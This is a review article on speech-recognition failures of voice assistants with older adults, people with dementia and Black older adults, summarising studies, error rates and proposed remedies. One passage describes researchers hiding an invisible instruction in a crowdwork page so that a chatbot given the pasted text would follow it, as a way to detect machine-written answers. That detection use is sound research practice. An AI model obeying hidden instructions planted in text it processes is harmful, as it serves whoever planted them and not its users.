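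People showed that they had noticed about 80% of the breakdowns, usually by trying again and sometimes by saying "no" or talking over the answer. Alexa made little use of these signals and started a repair itself, for example with a question, after only 29 of the 632 errors. Those repairs succeeded noticeably more often than the users' own, but 17 of the 29 followed unfinished requests, where the missing piece is obvious and a short answer supplies it, so the comparison doesn't show how well a question would work after a mishearing. *Navigating Errors* (Pulido, 2026), a master's thesis on voice assistants and ageing users, also found that fuller feedback seemed to help people recover when the assistant failed to carry out a request, but that the benefit may depend on the type of error. The thesis found no difference between age groups.

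In the interviews, the Baltimore participants blamed themselves for errors more often than they blamed the device (eight mentions to five). One woman said, "I could have been stumbling because I do that sometimes." Nearly two thirds of the errors came after a correct transcript, so much of this self-blame was misplaced.

### A ChatGPT skill in the third week

Halfway through the study, Mahmood and colleagues connected ChatGPT-3.5, a large language model, to Alexa as a "skill", Amazon's term for an add-on. Participants opened it by saying "Alexa, let's chat" or "Alexa, question", and could then ask follow-up questions without the wake word.

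People in only four of the 15 homes tried the skill, mostly on or near the day it arrived, and they produced 64 exchanges. Errors occurred in 20 of these (31%), compared with 43% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Mahmood and colleagues report that the next try fixed the error in 14.1% of exchanges with the skill and 8.7% of ordinary questions, but these percentages include exchanges that had no error. Among exchanges with errors, the next try fixed 9 of 20 (45%) with the skill and 36 of 176 (20%) without it. This large apparent improvement comes from a tiny sample of the few people keen enough to try a new feature.

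The model helped mainly by keeping track of the topic. Participant 15 said that she had trouble falling asleep, and the skill's suggestions included a dark bedroom. She asked why she should keep the room dark, but Alexa cut her off before she could say "to help with sleep". She repeated the question and got an answer about sleep. A model that keeps track of the topic would also have had a fair chance of handling "virus family" correctly.

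The model could not help when the surrounding Alexa software failed, because it received its text from the same recogniser and Alexa still determined when a person had finished speaking. Alexa captured three requests only in part, and the participants didn't retry any of them. "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough," said Participant 15. In an earlier laboratory study with younger adults by the same group, only about 9% of such errors led to a breakdown. Three errors are too few to establish a difference between age groups, and the settings differed, but a higher breakdown rate among older adults is consistent with slower speech.

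The most common difficulty was ending the conversation. When the skill asked what else it could help with, Participant 15 said, "Ummm, nothing else, thank you", and it replied that it didn't know about that. She said "No, nothing", and it began another answer. "Alexa, stop" finally worked. The model was also slow, so the skill filled the wait with small talk. When one woman asked how to make hard-boiled eggs, the skill asked how she unwinds, and she answered "I take a nap" before the instructions arrived.

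Many participants did not understand that their speaker now had two assistants, with different abilities and different ways to start and exit each one. Others saw no point in the skill. One man called it "too complicated, too cumbersome" and found the idea of an artificial conversation repugnant.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the two largest makers of smart speakers have since built language models into their assistants. Alexa+ users don't need a separate skill to talk to the model. Amazon says that after one "Alexa", people can go on talking for as long as the blue light shows. This would remove many chances for users to say "Alexis" or for the device to miss the wake word, although it still has to recognize the first "Alexa". The light is the only cue that Amazon mentions, so a person with poor sight, or one lying in bed facing the other way, may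 not know whether the device is still listening.

Interrupting Alexa is harder. People can break in without the wake word only on certain Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, and only while in view and facing the screen, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*. The Baltimore participants talked over Alexa 21 times in reaction to an error. On a small speaker like theirs, they would still need to say "Alexa" first.

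One Baltimore participant suggested that Alexa "could come back and say, can you clarify", as Alexa+ now does when a request is unclear. This works only if the software can tell that something is wrong. "Virus family" in the middle of a conversation about a politician is a strong hint of a recognition error. But "how do you spell parade?" is a plausible question, so even a much better language model would probably give the woman who wanted "puree" the same wrong answer.

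Continued Conversation is one of two ways to hold a conversation with Gemini for Home, Google's replacement for Google Assistant on speakers. It keeps the microphone on after an answer so that the user can follow up without saying "Hey Google". Google Assistant had offered this for free, but people who switched to Gemini for Home at first lost it. Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026) reports that Google brought it back in April 2026 after users asked for it. Someone has to turn it on in a phone app, but it then works for everyone in the house, including guests. Google says the assistant keeps track of the conversation and is better at ignoring household chatter.

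That filter could disadvantage hesitant speakers. In the Baltimore homes, Alexa's follow-up mode often picked up what people said after an error but labelled it as audio not intended for Alexa. A muttered "no, not that one" sounds like chatter but is a correction. Testing is needed to show whether Gemini for Home or Alexa+ can now distinguish corrections from chatter when the speaker is quiet or slurs.

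The other way is Gemini Live, which requires a paid subscription, allows interruptions and starts with "Hey Google, let's chat". According to Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Now Offers Seamless Back-and-Forth Conversations*, it listens for a follow-up question for up to about 15 seconds. That is generous for someone who needs time to think of the next question, but it doesn't mean that the assistant will wait 15 seconds for a missing word in the middle of a sentence.

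Gemini Live also brings back the problem of having two assistants in one speaker. Google says that users can't give commands such as turning on the lights during a chat, and that they can't chat while an alarm or timer is going off. Users have to remember which mode they are in and how to leave it, which is what gave older users the most trouble with the ChatGPT skill.

There seems to be no published count of how often Alexa+ or Gemini for Home fails with older speakers in their own homes, whether or not they have an accent or slurred speech. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, complained that they had to phrase commands exactly and that the assistant forgot what they had just said. These complaints fit the older Alexa better than Alexa+. A household that switches to Gemini for Home to test it can't go back to Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn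 about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, even if the person who uses it most found Google Assistant easier to talk to.

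## Older adults with dementia reading commands to Alexa

Mahmood and colleagues recorded mostly healthy older adults in Baltimore, and speech errors affected only 6% of the participants' exchanges with Alexa. The rate should be higher for people with dementia, which changes speech as well as memory. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, measured the difference on one narrow task, reading fixed commands to Alexa. They ran recordings of 83 older adults through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Thirty of the 83 were cognitively normal, 28 had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 25 had dementia.

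### Thirty commands over Zoom

Liang, Batsis and colleagues (2022) originally collected the recordings for *Evaluating voice-assistant commands for dementia detection*, which examined whether everyday commands could reveal early cognitive decline. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, most participants joined over Zoom from their own computers. Each read 30 commands from a shared screen, while a research assistant's laptop played their voice through a loudspeaker next to an Echo, which responded. The list had questions ("Alexa, what time is it?"), reminders ("Alexa, remind me to feed the dog at 7pm everyday") and commands to devices ("Alexa, turn the bedroom light on"). Alexa's servers kept a sound clip of each command. The collection, now in the online speech archive TalkBank, has grown to 101 people, 11 of whom took part in person.

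Cohn and colleagues analysed only the remote sessions. The people with dementia had a clinical diagnosis. The researchers grouped everyone else by their score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a 30-point screening test, counting 26 or more as normal and 20 to 25 as mild cognitive impairment (MCI). They tested two versions of Whisper, small (244 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and medium (769 million), and measured the word error rate (WER) against human transcripts of the clips. Both versions run on a laptop, so a clinic could use them without sending patients' voices elsewhere.

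### Two wrong words in six

The average word error rate was about 12% for cognitively normal people, 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for people with dementia. At these rates, the transcript of the six-word command "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light" would contain about two errors on average for a speaker with dementia and fewer than one for a cognitively normal speaker. Two errors might produce a harmless "Alexa, turn off bedroom lights" or a troublesome "Alexa, turn on the bathroom light".

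The people with dementia were also about seven years older than the cognitively normal group (78 against 71 on average). A statistical model that adjusts for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants puts the gap between these two groups at 14 percentage points instead of 20. Adding up the model's coefficients gives approximate gaps for each kind of command and each version of Whisper:

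| | Extra WER for people with dementia (percentage points, adjusted) |
|---|---|
| All commands, both versions | 14 |
| Device commands | 25 |
| Questions | 12 |
| Reminders | 5 |
| Whisper small | 22 |
| Whisper medium | 6 |

Device commands, which here include music and volume, had by far the worst results. They average only four or five words including "Alexa", so the recogniser has little context and each wrong word raises the WER more. One wrong word gives a WER of 50% in "Alexa, pause" but 10% in a ten-word reminder. Length explains only part of the difference, since the gap amounts to roughly one extra wrong word in an average device command and less than half a word in an average reminder.

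These commands matter a great deal to people who can't reach the switch. *You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024) describes a respite care home resident with multiple sclerosis who used Alexa to turn off the bedroom light without asking a carer. The resident said this was the first personal autonomy they had regained since their diagnosis.

The small gap for reminders can still matter, because the one wrong word in ten may be the hour the reminder should go off.

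The medium version of Whisper removed most of the adjusted gap, so much of the 32% is due to the small version's weakness. Larger models have not closed the gap entirely, though. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 and two other recognisers on German speech, and all three made the fewest errors with healthy speakers, more with people with MCI and the most with people with dementia.

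### Quieter, less steady voices

Cohn and colleagues also measured eight features of each clip, including speed, pitch and loudness. The people with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than the cognitively normal group. Their voices had more shimmer, which is uneven loudness from one vocal-fold cycle to the next. The MCI group did not differ overall from the cognitively normal group on any of the eight features.

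Three of the features predicted recognition errors, though weakly: lower loudness, more shimmer and fewer pauses. A change of one standard deviation across clips went with only 1 or 2 extra percentage points of WER, and loudness made almost no difference with the medium version. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps how people articulated particular words. The collection doesn't record which type of dementia each person had, so people whose illness slurs their speech can't be separated from those with typical Alzheimer's disease.

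Cohn and colleagues report an odd result for pauses and describe it inconsistently. In their results table, clips with a smaller share of silence had a higher WER, and the dementia group had the smaller share. One passage of their discussion agrees with the table, but another links fewer pauses to fewer errors. The table is the better source because it reports the fitted model.

Earlier research generally finds that people with dementia pause more, but Cohn and colleagues suggest that those in their sample may have left a shorter gap after "Alexa". Another explanation is that the data leave out the longest pauses. Alexa stops recording when a silence goes on too long, so a command with a long pause ends up partial or failed, as Liang and colleagues point out. Cohn and colleagues then kept only recordings that matched the script. The remaining recordings are largely of people reading straight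 through, so they can't show that pausing is harmless for Alexa users, let alone helpful.

The command most likely to cause pauses was to call a ten-digit phone number. When people left long silences between digits, Alexa could stop listening and give an error message. Fifteen of the first 40 participants never got the command through exactly, and ten of them were in the MCI group. Cohn and colleagues left the phone command out of their analysis because all groups made many errors on it.

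### Why the true rate may be higher or lower

Most of the study's limitations lead it to underestimate speech recognition errors for people with dementia. Participants read commands from a screen, so they did not have to remember what Alexa can do, choose their words or find them in time. Whisper also transcribes read speech more accurately than spontaneous speech. Cohn and colleagues therefore call their figures a conservative estimate.

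The exclusions also lower the average error rate. The researchers removed four people with MoCA scores below 10, who had struggled to read whole sentences aloud; one had completed three commands and another only two. They also report dropping two people with dementia who had trouble saying the wake word and so left very few usable recordings. At home, Alexa would have ignored most of what these two said, but the average doesn't include them.

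Failed attempts also seem to be missing from the analysis. It covers about 2,350 clips, slightly fewer than one per command for each participant, but the first 40 participants needed an average of 42 commands to get through the list, counting repeats and short replies such as "stop".

The choice of recogniser raises the estimated error rate. Whisper small and medium are modest general-purpose models, whereas Amazon can train its recogniser on commands people give to Alexa. The remote set-up probably raised the error rate too, since the voices passed through a home microphone, an internet call and a loudspeaker before Alexa recorded them. This may have degraded quiet voices most. However, the loudspeaker stood close to the Echo, so nobody had to be heard from across a bedroom.

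For these reasons, 32% is a poor guide to how often a current Alexa would mishear someone with dementia. There is better evidence that a gap exists between people with dementia and healthy people, because it appears in Alexa's own logs. In *Early Detection of Cognitive Decline Using Voice Assistant Commands*, Kurtz, Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an earlier version of the collection. The classifiers used only which commands on the list Alexa had transcribed exactly and how many clips it could not understand at all. They told the two groups apart about 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants presumably misread some of the failed commands, so the result reflects both reading errors and recognition errors.

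### Why MCI looks harmless here

Classifiers using the same two kinds of information told people with MCI from healthy people with 44% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Kurtz and colleagues attribute this to the task, which both groups could easily finish by reading.

In *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 35 older adults a harder task than reading, which was to compose their own commands from keywords such as "check weather". Participants used more commands than when reading, and the increase was largest for those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which suggests that they needed more attempts. Classifiers also separated people with and without MCI slightly better (82% against 78% for the best type). These results show that reading tasks miss some of the effects of MCI on spoken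 requests. The experiment doesn't measure recognition errors, because Lin and colleagues deleted commands that Alexa could not understand.

Alexa may have more trouble recognising people with MCI even when they read the commands aloud. Among the first 40 participants, it recorded but failed to recognise 63 of 955 commands from the MCI group (6.6%) and 11 of 730 from the healthy group (1.5%). A few people accounted for many of the failures, and one of them had a MoCA score of 17, below the range that Cohn and colleagues count as MCI.

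Liang and colleagues also report WERs of 27% for the MCI group and 22% for the healthy group, which Cohn and colleagues cite as earlier evidence that MCI raises the error rate. But these figures measure how much Alexa's transcripts differed from those of another recogniser, not from what people said, so they don't contradict the finding that the two groups had about the same error rate.

Sorting people by a screening score may also have hidden a difference. Kurtz and colleagues mention participants with dementia who scored 23, and others with MCI who scored as low as 17. If some people in the "normal" and "MCI" groups were misclassified, the two averages would move closer together. Together with the German results, this makes it likely that people with MCI face more recognition errors at home than the 14% suggests, especially when they have to come up with the words themselves.

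### Remedies that nobody has tried on these speakers

Cohn and colleagues propose four changes to voice assistants but have not tested any of them. The first is to train recognisers on the speech of people with dementia and then adapt them to each user. Users would read a few short phrases during set-up and again from time to time, because their voice changes as the illness progresses. Adapting to one speaker has reduced errors for people with other speech impairments, but the people who need the most help may be unable to read the calibration phrases.

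Adapting a voice assistant to each user makes more sense than adapting it to a diagnosis. Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, found that people with lower MoCA scores read the Alexa commands more slowly on average. But the study's three groups overlapped so much that a single dementia setting would be too slow for some users and too fast for others.

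Their second proposal is to let the user or a carer correct transcripts later, when there is no hurry. The assistant would set aside requests it was unsure about and play each recording alongside its text. The corrections would help adapt the recogniser. Many people don't notice recognition errors as they happen, and correcting them on the spot is even harder for someone with cognitive impairment. Similar correction by hearing collaborators has reduced the WER of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

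This would improve future requests, but it wouldn't turn off the light on the night Alexa misheard. It would also miss errors that the recogniser made confidently, such as transcribing "turn off" as "turn on". The recordings may also include things that a person doesn't want a daughter or paid carer to hear. Cohn and colleagues say that users should decide whether and when a carer can listen.

The simplest remedy is probably for the device to wait longer for speakers to finish, as the adaptive listening option on the Baltimore speakers does. Cohn and colleagues recommend longer waits because the people with dementia spoke slowly. They also suggest turning up the microphone for quiet speakers and signaling clearly that the device is listening. Their data don't show how long the device should wait, because Alexa had already cut off the longest pauses.

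Finally, they recommend a way to activate the assistant without the wake word, such as a physical or on-screen button, for people like the two whose recordings they had to drop. This fits the findings of *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bizilj Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues, 2025), a review of 83 studies, which found that people with MCI prefer combining speech with text or pictures and touch.

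### Asking for the missing word

Having the assistant wait longer helps only if the person finds the word. When a friend stops after "turn off the...", people often ask "the what?", which saves the friend from starting again. Addlesee and Eshghi wanted to know whether an assistant could do the same for people with dementia. Current assistants tend to interrupt them, so they have to repeat the whole request.

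They first compared this approach with guessing the rest of the sentence. They and an earlier collaborator made 21,000 unfinished questions by cutting the final name from complete questions in existing test sets, because people often pause before names. For example, "Who was the father of Queen Elizabeth II?" became "Who was the father of". The software turned each fragment into a database query with a placeholder for the missing name. Once it received the name, it filled in the placeholder and looked up the answer.

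| What the software received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The complete question | 46.40% |
| The fragment, then the missing words | 45.63% |
| The fragment, with a general question-answering model guessing the rest | 11.30% |
| The fragment, with a model trained on cut-off questions guessing the rest | 15.45% |

Asking for the rest of the question therefore lowered the rate of correct answers by less than one percentage point, while guessing lost most of the correct answers. The guesses were often plausible but wrong. The trained model completed "Who wrote" with *The Great Gatsby* when the question was about *Harry Potter*, and completed the royal question with Sigmund Freud. Guessing might work better for a smart speaker in a home with two lamps, where "turn off the" has few possible endings. The overall rates are low because the question-answering system was weak even with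 complete questions. A newer system would answer more of them, but it still couldn't determine from "Who wrote" which book the speaker meant.

The assistant also has to respond to an unfinished question with a sensible question of its own. Addlesee and Eshghi showed crowd workers 250 of the unfinished questions and collected 12 replies to each, 3,000 in all. To catch workers who used a chatbot, they put an invisible instruction in the page that a chatbot would follow if someone pasted in the text. They discarded 32.3% of the submissions as machine-written. In the most common kind of human reply (41%), the worker repeated the last few words and added a question word, as in "the population of where?".

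The researchers then tested whether large language models could produce similar questions. Without examples, GPT-4 usually replied with a full sentence. When it used a question word, the word was one that a person had chosen for the same fragment only 12% of the time. After seeing nine human examples, it matched people 98% of the time. The largest Llama 2 model reached 92%, but most of the smaller models failed even with examples. These models are now old, so the difference in size probably matters less than it did.

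Last, the researchers checked whether the models could use the user's answer. They gave each model the complete question and, separately, the exchange in three parts (the fragment, the model's own clarifying question and the missing words), then compared its two answers. GPT-4's answers matched exactly in 50% of cases, and the two open models' answers matched in 22%. Many of the other pairs differed only in wording, such as "a Belgian" and "A person from Belgium is called a Belgian".

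These experiments used typed text, and the words supplied to fill the gaps were always correct. Real users would be less reliable. Someone who stopped because they couldn't find a word may still not find it when the assistant asks, and some people may lose their train of thought when a voice interrupts them. But hearing the last few words repeated could help a person continue the sentence. It could also expose a recognition error, since someone who said "turn off" and hears "Turn on the what?" can tell that the assistant misheard.

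Addlesee and Eshghi had not tried their approach with people with dementia when they published it. They had built it into an assistant for the waiting room of a hospital memory clinic and planned to test it there with patients. GPT-4 did best in the experiments, but using it would have sent patients' conversations to OpenAI, so the clinic's assistant would have to use a model running on the hospital's own computers.

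## Black older adults asking a voice assistant about their health

People asking a voice assistant about their health at home choose their own words, unlike the participants in the dementia study, who read commands from a screen. Their word choice and pronunciation depend partly on where and among whom they grew up. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) observed 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit asking a Google Home smart speaker health questions. Many said they had to change the way they spoke to be understood.

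### Two hundred health questions

The 25 women and five men were 60 to 84 years old, and 17 had never used a smart speaker. Seventeen of the 30 had at least a bachelor's degree, and Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that the group was unusually well educated.

For five days, the participants kept a paper diary of health questions they would ask a website or an assistant. Interviewers then asked how they would find the answers. Each person later tried the Google Home with a researcher, 19 of them over Zoom because of the pandemic. Participants asked the device about a new medicine, the symptoms of high blood pressure, diabetes and diet, and anything else about their own health. The researchers compared recordings of the sessions with the device's log of requests.

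People made 12 or 13 requests each on average. Harrington and colleagues sorted 200 health questions by topic. The most common topics were managing an existing illness and the doses or effects of medicines, with 39 questions each, followed by recognising or understanding an illness (35), diet (30) and safe ranges for readings such as blood sugar (19). The ranking partly reflects the scenarios, which steered people towards medicines, blood pressure and diabetes. But some questions were personal. One woman asked what numbers to aim for as an African American in her sixties who was obese and pre-diabetic. Someone else asked whether it was all right to drink eucalyptus oil, which is poisonous.

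### Changing one's speech for the device

Code-switching means moving between languages, or between varieties of one language, to suit the listener or setting. Many Black Americans switch between African American English and the standard English that schools and employers expect. For example, a woman might tell her sister "I'm fixin' to take my water pill" and tell a pharmacist "I'm about to take my diuretic". A 71-year-old in the study described the way people talk to a voice assistant in the same terms: "it's kind of like a code-switching… We do it all the time".

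Participants described avoiding "gonna", "wanna" and "fixin'", pronouncing words more carefully and using a flatter tone of voice. One woman put the requirement as "No ebonic", referring to Ebonics, an older name for African American English. She added that names had to be familiar to white people.

A 72-year-old woman said that talking to the device "didn't feel comfortable", because she had to decide exactly what to ask and how to phrase it. She would have needed to write her questions down first. Another woman of the same age wanted her answer at once and said that working out how to ask was "defeating my purpose". Some people gave up on a question that had failed and asked about something else.

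Harrington and colleagues don't count how often people changed their speech, and some of the participants' comments are predictions. One participant, who had never used an assistant, said that you must speak standard English to be understood, then added "I would imagine".

For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African American adults of various ages record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they talked to get better results. The proportion among African Americans in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose people who already believed that their way of speaking caused errors. Fifteen participants agreed that they had to adapt because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, while nine disagreed.

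The experiment in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) measured such changes by asking Black adults to put the same questions to an imagined voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. According to a press release on Newswise (2024), it had 19 participants, all of whom had had problems with voice technology, and produced 153 recordings. People spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less, which fits the flatter tone that Harrington's participants described.

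The size of the change did not depend on how often a person reported recognition errors, so the change seems to be more a general habit when talking to machines than a reaction to particular failures. Some of Harrington's participants likewise assumed that they would need to speak standard English before they had said anything to the Google Home.

### Why the questions failed

The most common difficulty was waking the device, which 28 of the 30 participants had trouble doing. This had little to do with dialect. The device responds to "Hey Google" or "Okay Google", but people said "Hi Google", "Hello Google" or just "Google", as they might to a person. One participant started 13 of 14 requests with "Google" alone. When nothing happened, people often repeated the phrase louder or more distinctly, which could not help because the phrase was wrong.

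The device also cut people off. When one woman said she was a borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes, it stopped listening after "is there any information" and told her about glucose intolerance. Trying to speak correctly may have made this worse, since participants said having to word questions precisely often made them pause, and a long enough pause ends the request.

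Pronunciation and dialect grammar can cause errors in speech recognition itself. For example, a recogniser may replace "fixin' to" with something more common in its training recordings. A 67-year-old participant who often used an Echo Dot while cooking said that her voice "just doesn't register clearly with it". Participants had good reason to suspect recognition errors, since a 2020 test of five companies' recognisers found up to twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

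Unfamiliar phrasing causes trouble at a later stage, intent recognition. Google Home couldn't answer "how do I find if I'm diabetic", but when the participant asked "what do I do if I'm diabetic" instead, it listed early symptoms, as she had wanted. A man who took several blood pressure medicines couldn't think of a name and asked for some names. The device couldn't help until he told it to list the blood pressure medications on the market. Speakers of any dialect might have phrased these questions as the participants first did.

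Sometimes the assistant had no answer suited to the person asking. People asked how many of those infected with the coronavirus were people of colour, or which readings were healthy for someone of their race and sex, and Google Home often replied that it didn't understand. Someone who expects to be misheard takes that reply as a sign of a problem with their speech, even if the device transcribed every word correctly.

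Harrington and colleagues argue that culture explains many of the failures better than age does. Their evidence is limited because they had no comparison group and did not measure recognition errors. None of the failed questions they quote clearly resulted from misheard pronunciation or grammar. In the Baltimore homes, where only three of the 19 participants were African American, people also got the wake word wrong, were cut off and had to reword requests. Harrington's participants probably faced the usual difficulties of new users plus a higher rate of misrecognition, but the study can't show how much each contributed.

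### A useful skill that costs effort

One could see code-switching for a voice assistant as an ordinary skill that solves the problem, since most people talk differently to machines. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) had American adults and children hold the same scripted exchange with an Amazon Echo and with a person. Both age groups spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to the Echo, although it made the same planned mistakes as the person. Black older adults also have decades of practice at adjusting their speech. Harrington and colleagues regard this as a strength that helped participants explain clearly what was wrong with the device.

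Changing how one speaks to the device also sometimes works. A young woman in the diary study said she got different results when she did not speak in her dialect, and both of the Google Home questions about diabetes and blood pressure medicines worked after rewording. But success with rewording is not evidence that giving up one's dialect helps. The experiment with imagined listeners did not test whether slower, flatter speech is easier for a recogniser. Slower speech could even cause new failures if the gaps between words grow long enough for the device to stop listening.

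There is better evidence that adapting has negative emotional effects. In the diary study, 20 of the 30 participants said having to change their speech bothered them, 16 said it frustrated them and five said it made them self-conscious. One woman of about 19 objected that she had to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

A controlled experiment found that recognition errors also affect Black and white users differently. Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Race Psychological Responses to Failures of Automatic Speech Recognition*, recruited 54 Black and 54 white adults to try what they believed was a new voice assistant, but a researcher was playing prepared replies. About 36% of the replies were wrong for half of each group and about 7% for the other half, regardless of how clearly participants spoke.

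Frequent errors made Black participants more self-conscious and lowered their mood and self-esteem, but did not affect white participants this way. Black participants also rated the error-prone assistant lower than the accurate one (4.46 against 5.30), while white participants' ratings hardly differed (5.06 against 4.77). Since both groups heard the same mistakes, the difference must come from what the mistakes meant to them. Wenzel and colleagues compare the errors to microaggressions, everyday slights such as being asked to repeat yourself because of how you talk. Their participants were 26 years old on average, so the effect on older adults could be larger or smaller.

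Code-switching is probably harder for someone with memory loss, although none of these studies tested that, because it means holding a question in mind while finding another way to say it, then doing so again if the device fails. Masina and colleagues' Google Home users also did worse when their general cognition was weaker. Writing a question down first would help with memory, but it gives up much of the convenience of speaking. Many people are likely to have memory loss and also need to code-switch, because African Americans are about twice as likely as other Americans to develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, according to Bosco, Shojaei and colleagues (2024) in *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*.

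Code-switching takes skill, but it is a poor solution to recognition failures. Only a few anecdotes suggest that it helps people get answers, and it is hardest for people whose memory is failing.

Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, looked for ways to reduce the harm errors cause. They interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of them multilingual, who had all had bad experiences with voice assistants. They propose, among other things, that the assistant direct blame away from the user. That could matter to the many participants in Harrington's study who blamed their own technical skills, and to the five in the diary study who blamed the way they spoke. People with Parkinson's disease also report blaming themselves. However, an apology still leaves a question about a medicine unanswered, and the proposals still need testing in real use.

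### Answers that suit the listener

Some problems would remain even with perfect speech recognition. Bosco and colleagues had 15 older Black adults, none with signs of cognitive decline, ask a voice assistant called Lola about dementia. A researcher listened and triggered prewritten replies, so the participants didn't depend on a recogniser. Pressing "start" on a phone replaced the wake word.

Participants still found the assistant hard to use. It spoke too fast for people who wanted to take notes, and they wanted it to offer to repeat the answer more slowly. They also wanted to save answers and know who was responsible for them. One was pleased that Lola gave the phone number of a person she could call. Such features would be at least as useful to someone who forgets the answer soon after hearing it.

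Green, Polite and colleagues (2025), in *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants*, asked 26 Black adults aged 59 and over to comment on plans for a programme in which a voice assistant would guide people through recovery from serious illness, leading exercises and giving advice on food and falls. The participants watched three videos of an older woman using the assistant, and 15 of them also discussed twelve illustrated scenarios individually. None of them spoke to a working assistant, so the study can't show whether one would have recognised their speech. The group was fairly wealthy, with 17 of the 26 reporting household incomes above $75,000.

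Many participants felt that the designers had a white user in mind. In one video the assistant read *Pride and Prejudice* aloud during breathing exercises, and one man said he wouldn't like to exercise to that. Another noticed that none of the books offered were "Black books". A woman didn't want to "hear a white person in my house all day" giving her instructions.

They did not agree on what should replace it. One man suggested the comedian Redd Foxx, and another in the same group thought that went too far. Several people disliked the Spanish accent of the woman in the videos, and one said she spoke English "but not clearly enough". Similarly, a participant in Harrington's study imagined that a voice assistant must struggle with her son-in-law's Spanish accent, and admitted that she struggled with it too. A choice of voices would probably suit more people than a single voice designed to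 represent Black users.

Tailoring health advice to a listener is riskier than tailoring the assistant's voice. One participant said that cholesterol levels considered high for white people are a normal baseline for Black people. Green and colleagues cite research showing that cholesterol is linked to somewhat different risks in the two groups, but this doesn't mean high cholesterol is harmless for Black people. An assistant that agreed with the participant would sound culturally aware but could discourage someone from getting treatment.

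### What has changed since the Google Home sessions

Harrington and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and early 2021, before Google and Amazon rebuilt their assistants around large language models. These models should remove many of the failures caused by phrasing. A current model would have little trouble understanding a man who says he can't remember the name of his blood pressure medicine and asks for suggestions. People can also ask follow-up questions without a wake word, which should prevent some of the "Hi Google" errors.

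It is less clear how much has changed for people who speak African American English. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), a study of what Black Americans want from chatbots, cites 2024 research on the "invisible labor" that speakers of the dialect still do to be understood by language technology, and on the emotional toll of that labor. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that the dialect remains underrepresented in these models' training text. An assistant could therefore transcribe a question correctly and still misinterpret it, so dialect grammar could be a problem for intent recognition as well as speech recognition.

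More fluent assistants also bring a new risk, because people may believe a false answer, whereas Google Home's frustrating "Sorry, I don't understand" at least showed them they needed to look elsewhere. Green and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some language models repeated the false belief that Black people feel less pain than white people. Those models are old now, but the mistake shows why health answers need checking by race as well as for general accuracy.

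No one appears to have repeated Harrington's sessions with Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. A repeat would be most informative if it included white older adults from similar neighbourhoods and had each person ask the same question twice, once in their everyday speech and once in the way they would normally talk to a device. This could show how much code-switching improves recognition and how much longer it takes.

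## Tests of speech recognition by accent and by age

Some of the Black older adults who tried a Google Home suspected that it misheard them because of how they spoke, but nobody in that study counted recognition errors. In other tests, researchers run the same recordings through several recognisers and count the errors by comparing each transcript with one that a person has checked. These tests can show how much worse a recogniser does with one group of voices than with another.

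Tay and colleagues built WildASR (2026) to test speech recognisers on one difficulty at a time. It contains recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The team tested seven recognisers on it, all from 2025 or earlier. Some recordings test the effect of the room and microphone, some test very short or cut-off speech, and some test the effect of the speaker, with separate sets for accents, children and older adults. The speaker sets cover only English and Chinese, because good recordings of children and older people are scarce in Japanese and Korean.

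### Accent and age in WildASR

Tay and colleagues took their older English speakers, anyone aged 50 or over, from GLOBE, a collection of clean recordings made for building synthetic voices. Their older Chinese speakers came from SeniorTalk, which contains conversations among very old people. The researchers checked the age and accent listed for each speaker, threw out noisy or unintelligible clips, and then selected by hand the clips in which age stood out more than dialect.

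The Chinese accent set covers regional varieties of Mandarin but not Cantonese, which Mandarin speakers can't understand. The English set was meant to represent second-language accents, but two of its three largest groups are Canadians (12.4%) and Australians (12.1%), most of whom grew up speaking English.

| Recogniser | English accents (WER) | English speakers over 50 (WER) | Chinese accents (CER) | Older Chinese speakers (CER) |
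|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.1% | 0.2% | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6% | 1.1% | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 1.8% | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0.7% | 62.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| Nova 2 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Scribe V1 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 37.9% | 42.3% |
| Average | 4.3% | 1.3% | 44.1% | 39.5% |
| Baseline: clean read speech, average | 4.1% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

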